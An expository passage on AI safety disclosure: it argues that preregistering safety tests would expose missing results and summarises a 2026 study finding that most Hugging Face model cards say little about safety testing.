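Preregistration would come closer to solving the problem. Social scientists use it to commit publicly to a study's design before they see the results. If developers listed their planned safety tests before running them, readers would notice a missing result, and the developers would have to explain it. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to such a plan, but at the time of the study it was empty for every benchmark in the collection.

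Nearly all popular open-weight models now have a model card, the format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018, but many cards say little about safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found cards for 498 of them. Only 376 had any safety-specific information, which was often a general warning with no description of a test. Download counts did not predict how much a card said about safety and governance, while the developer's identity was a much better predictor. Customers' choices therefore seem to have put little pressure on developers to disclose more.
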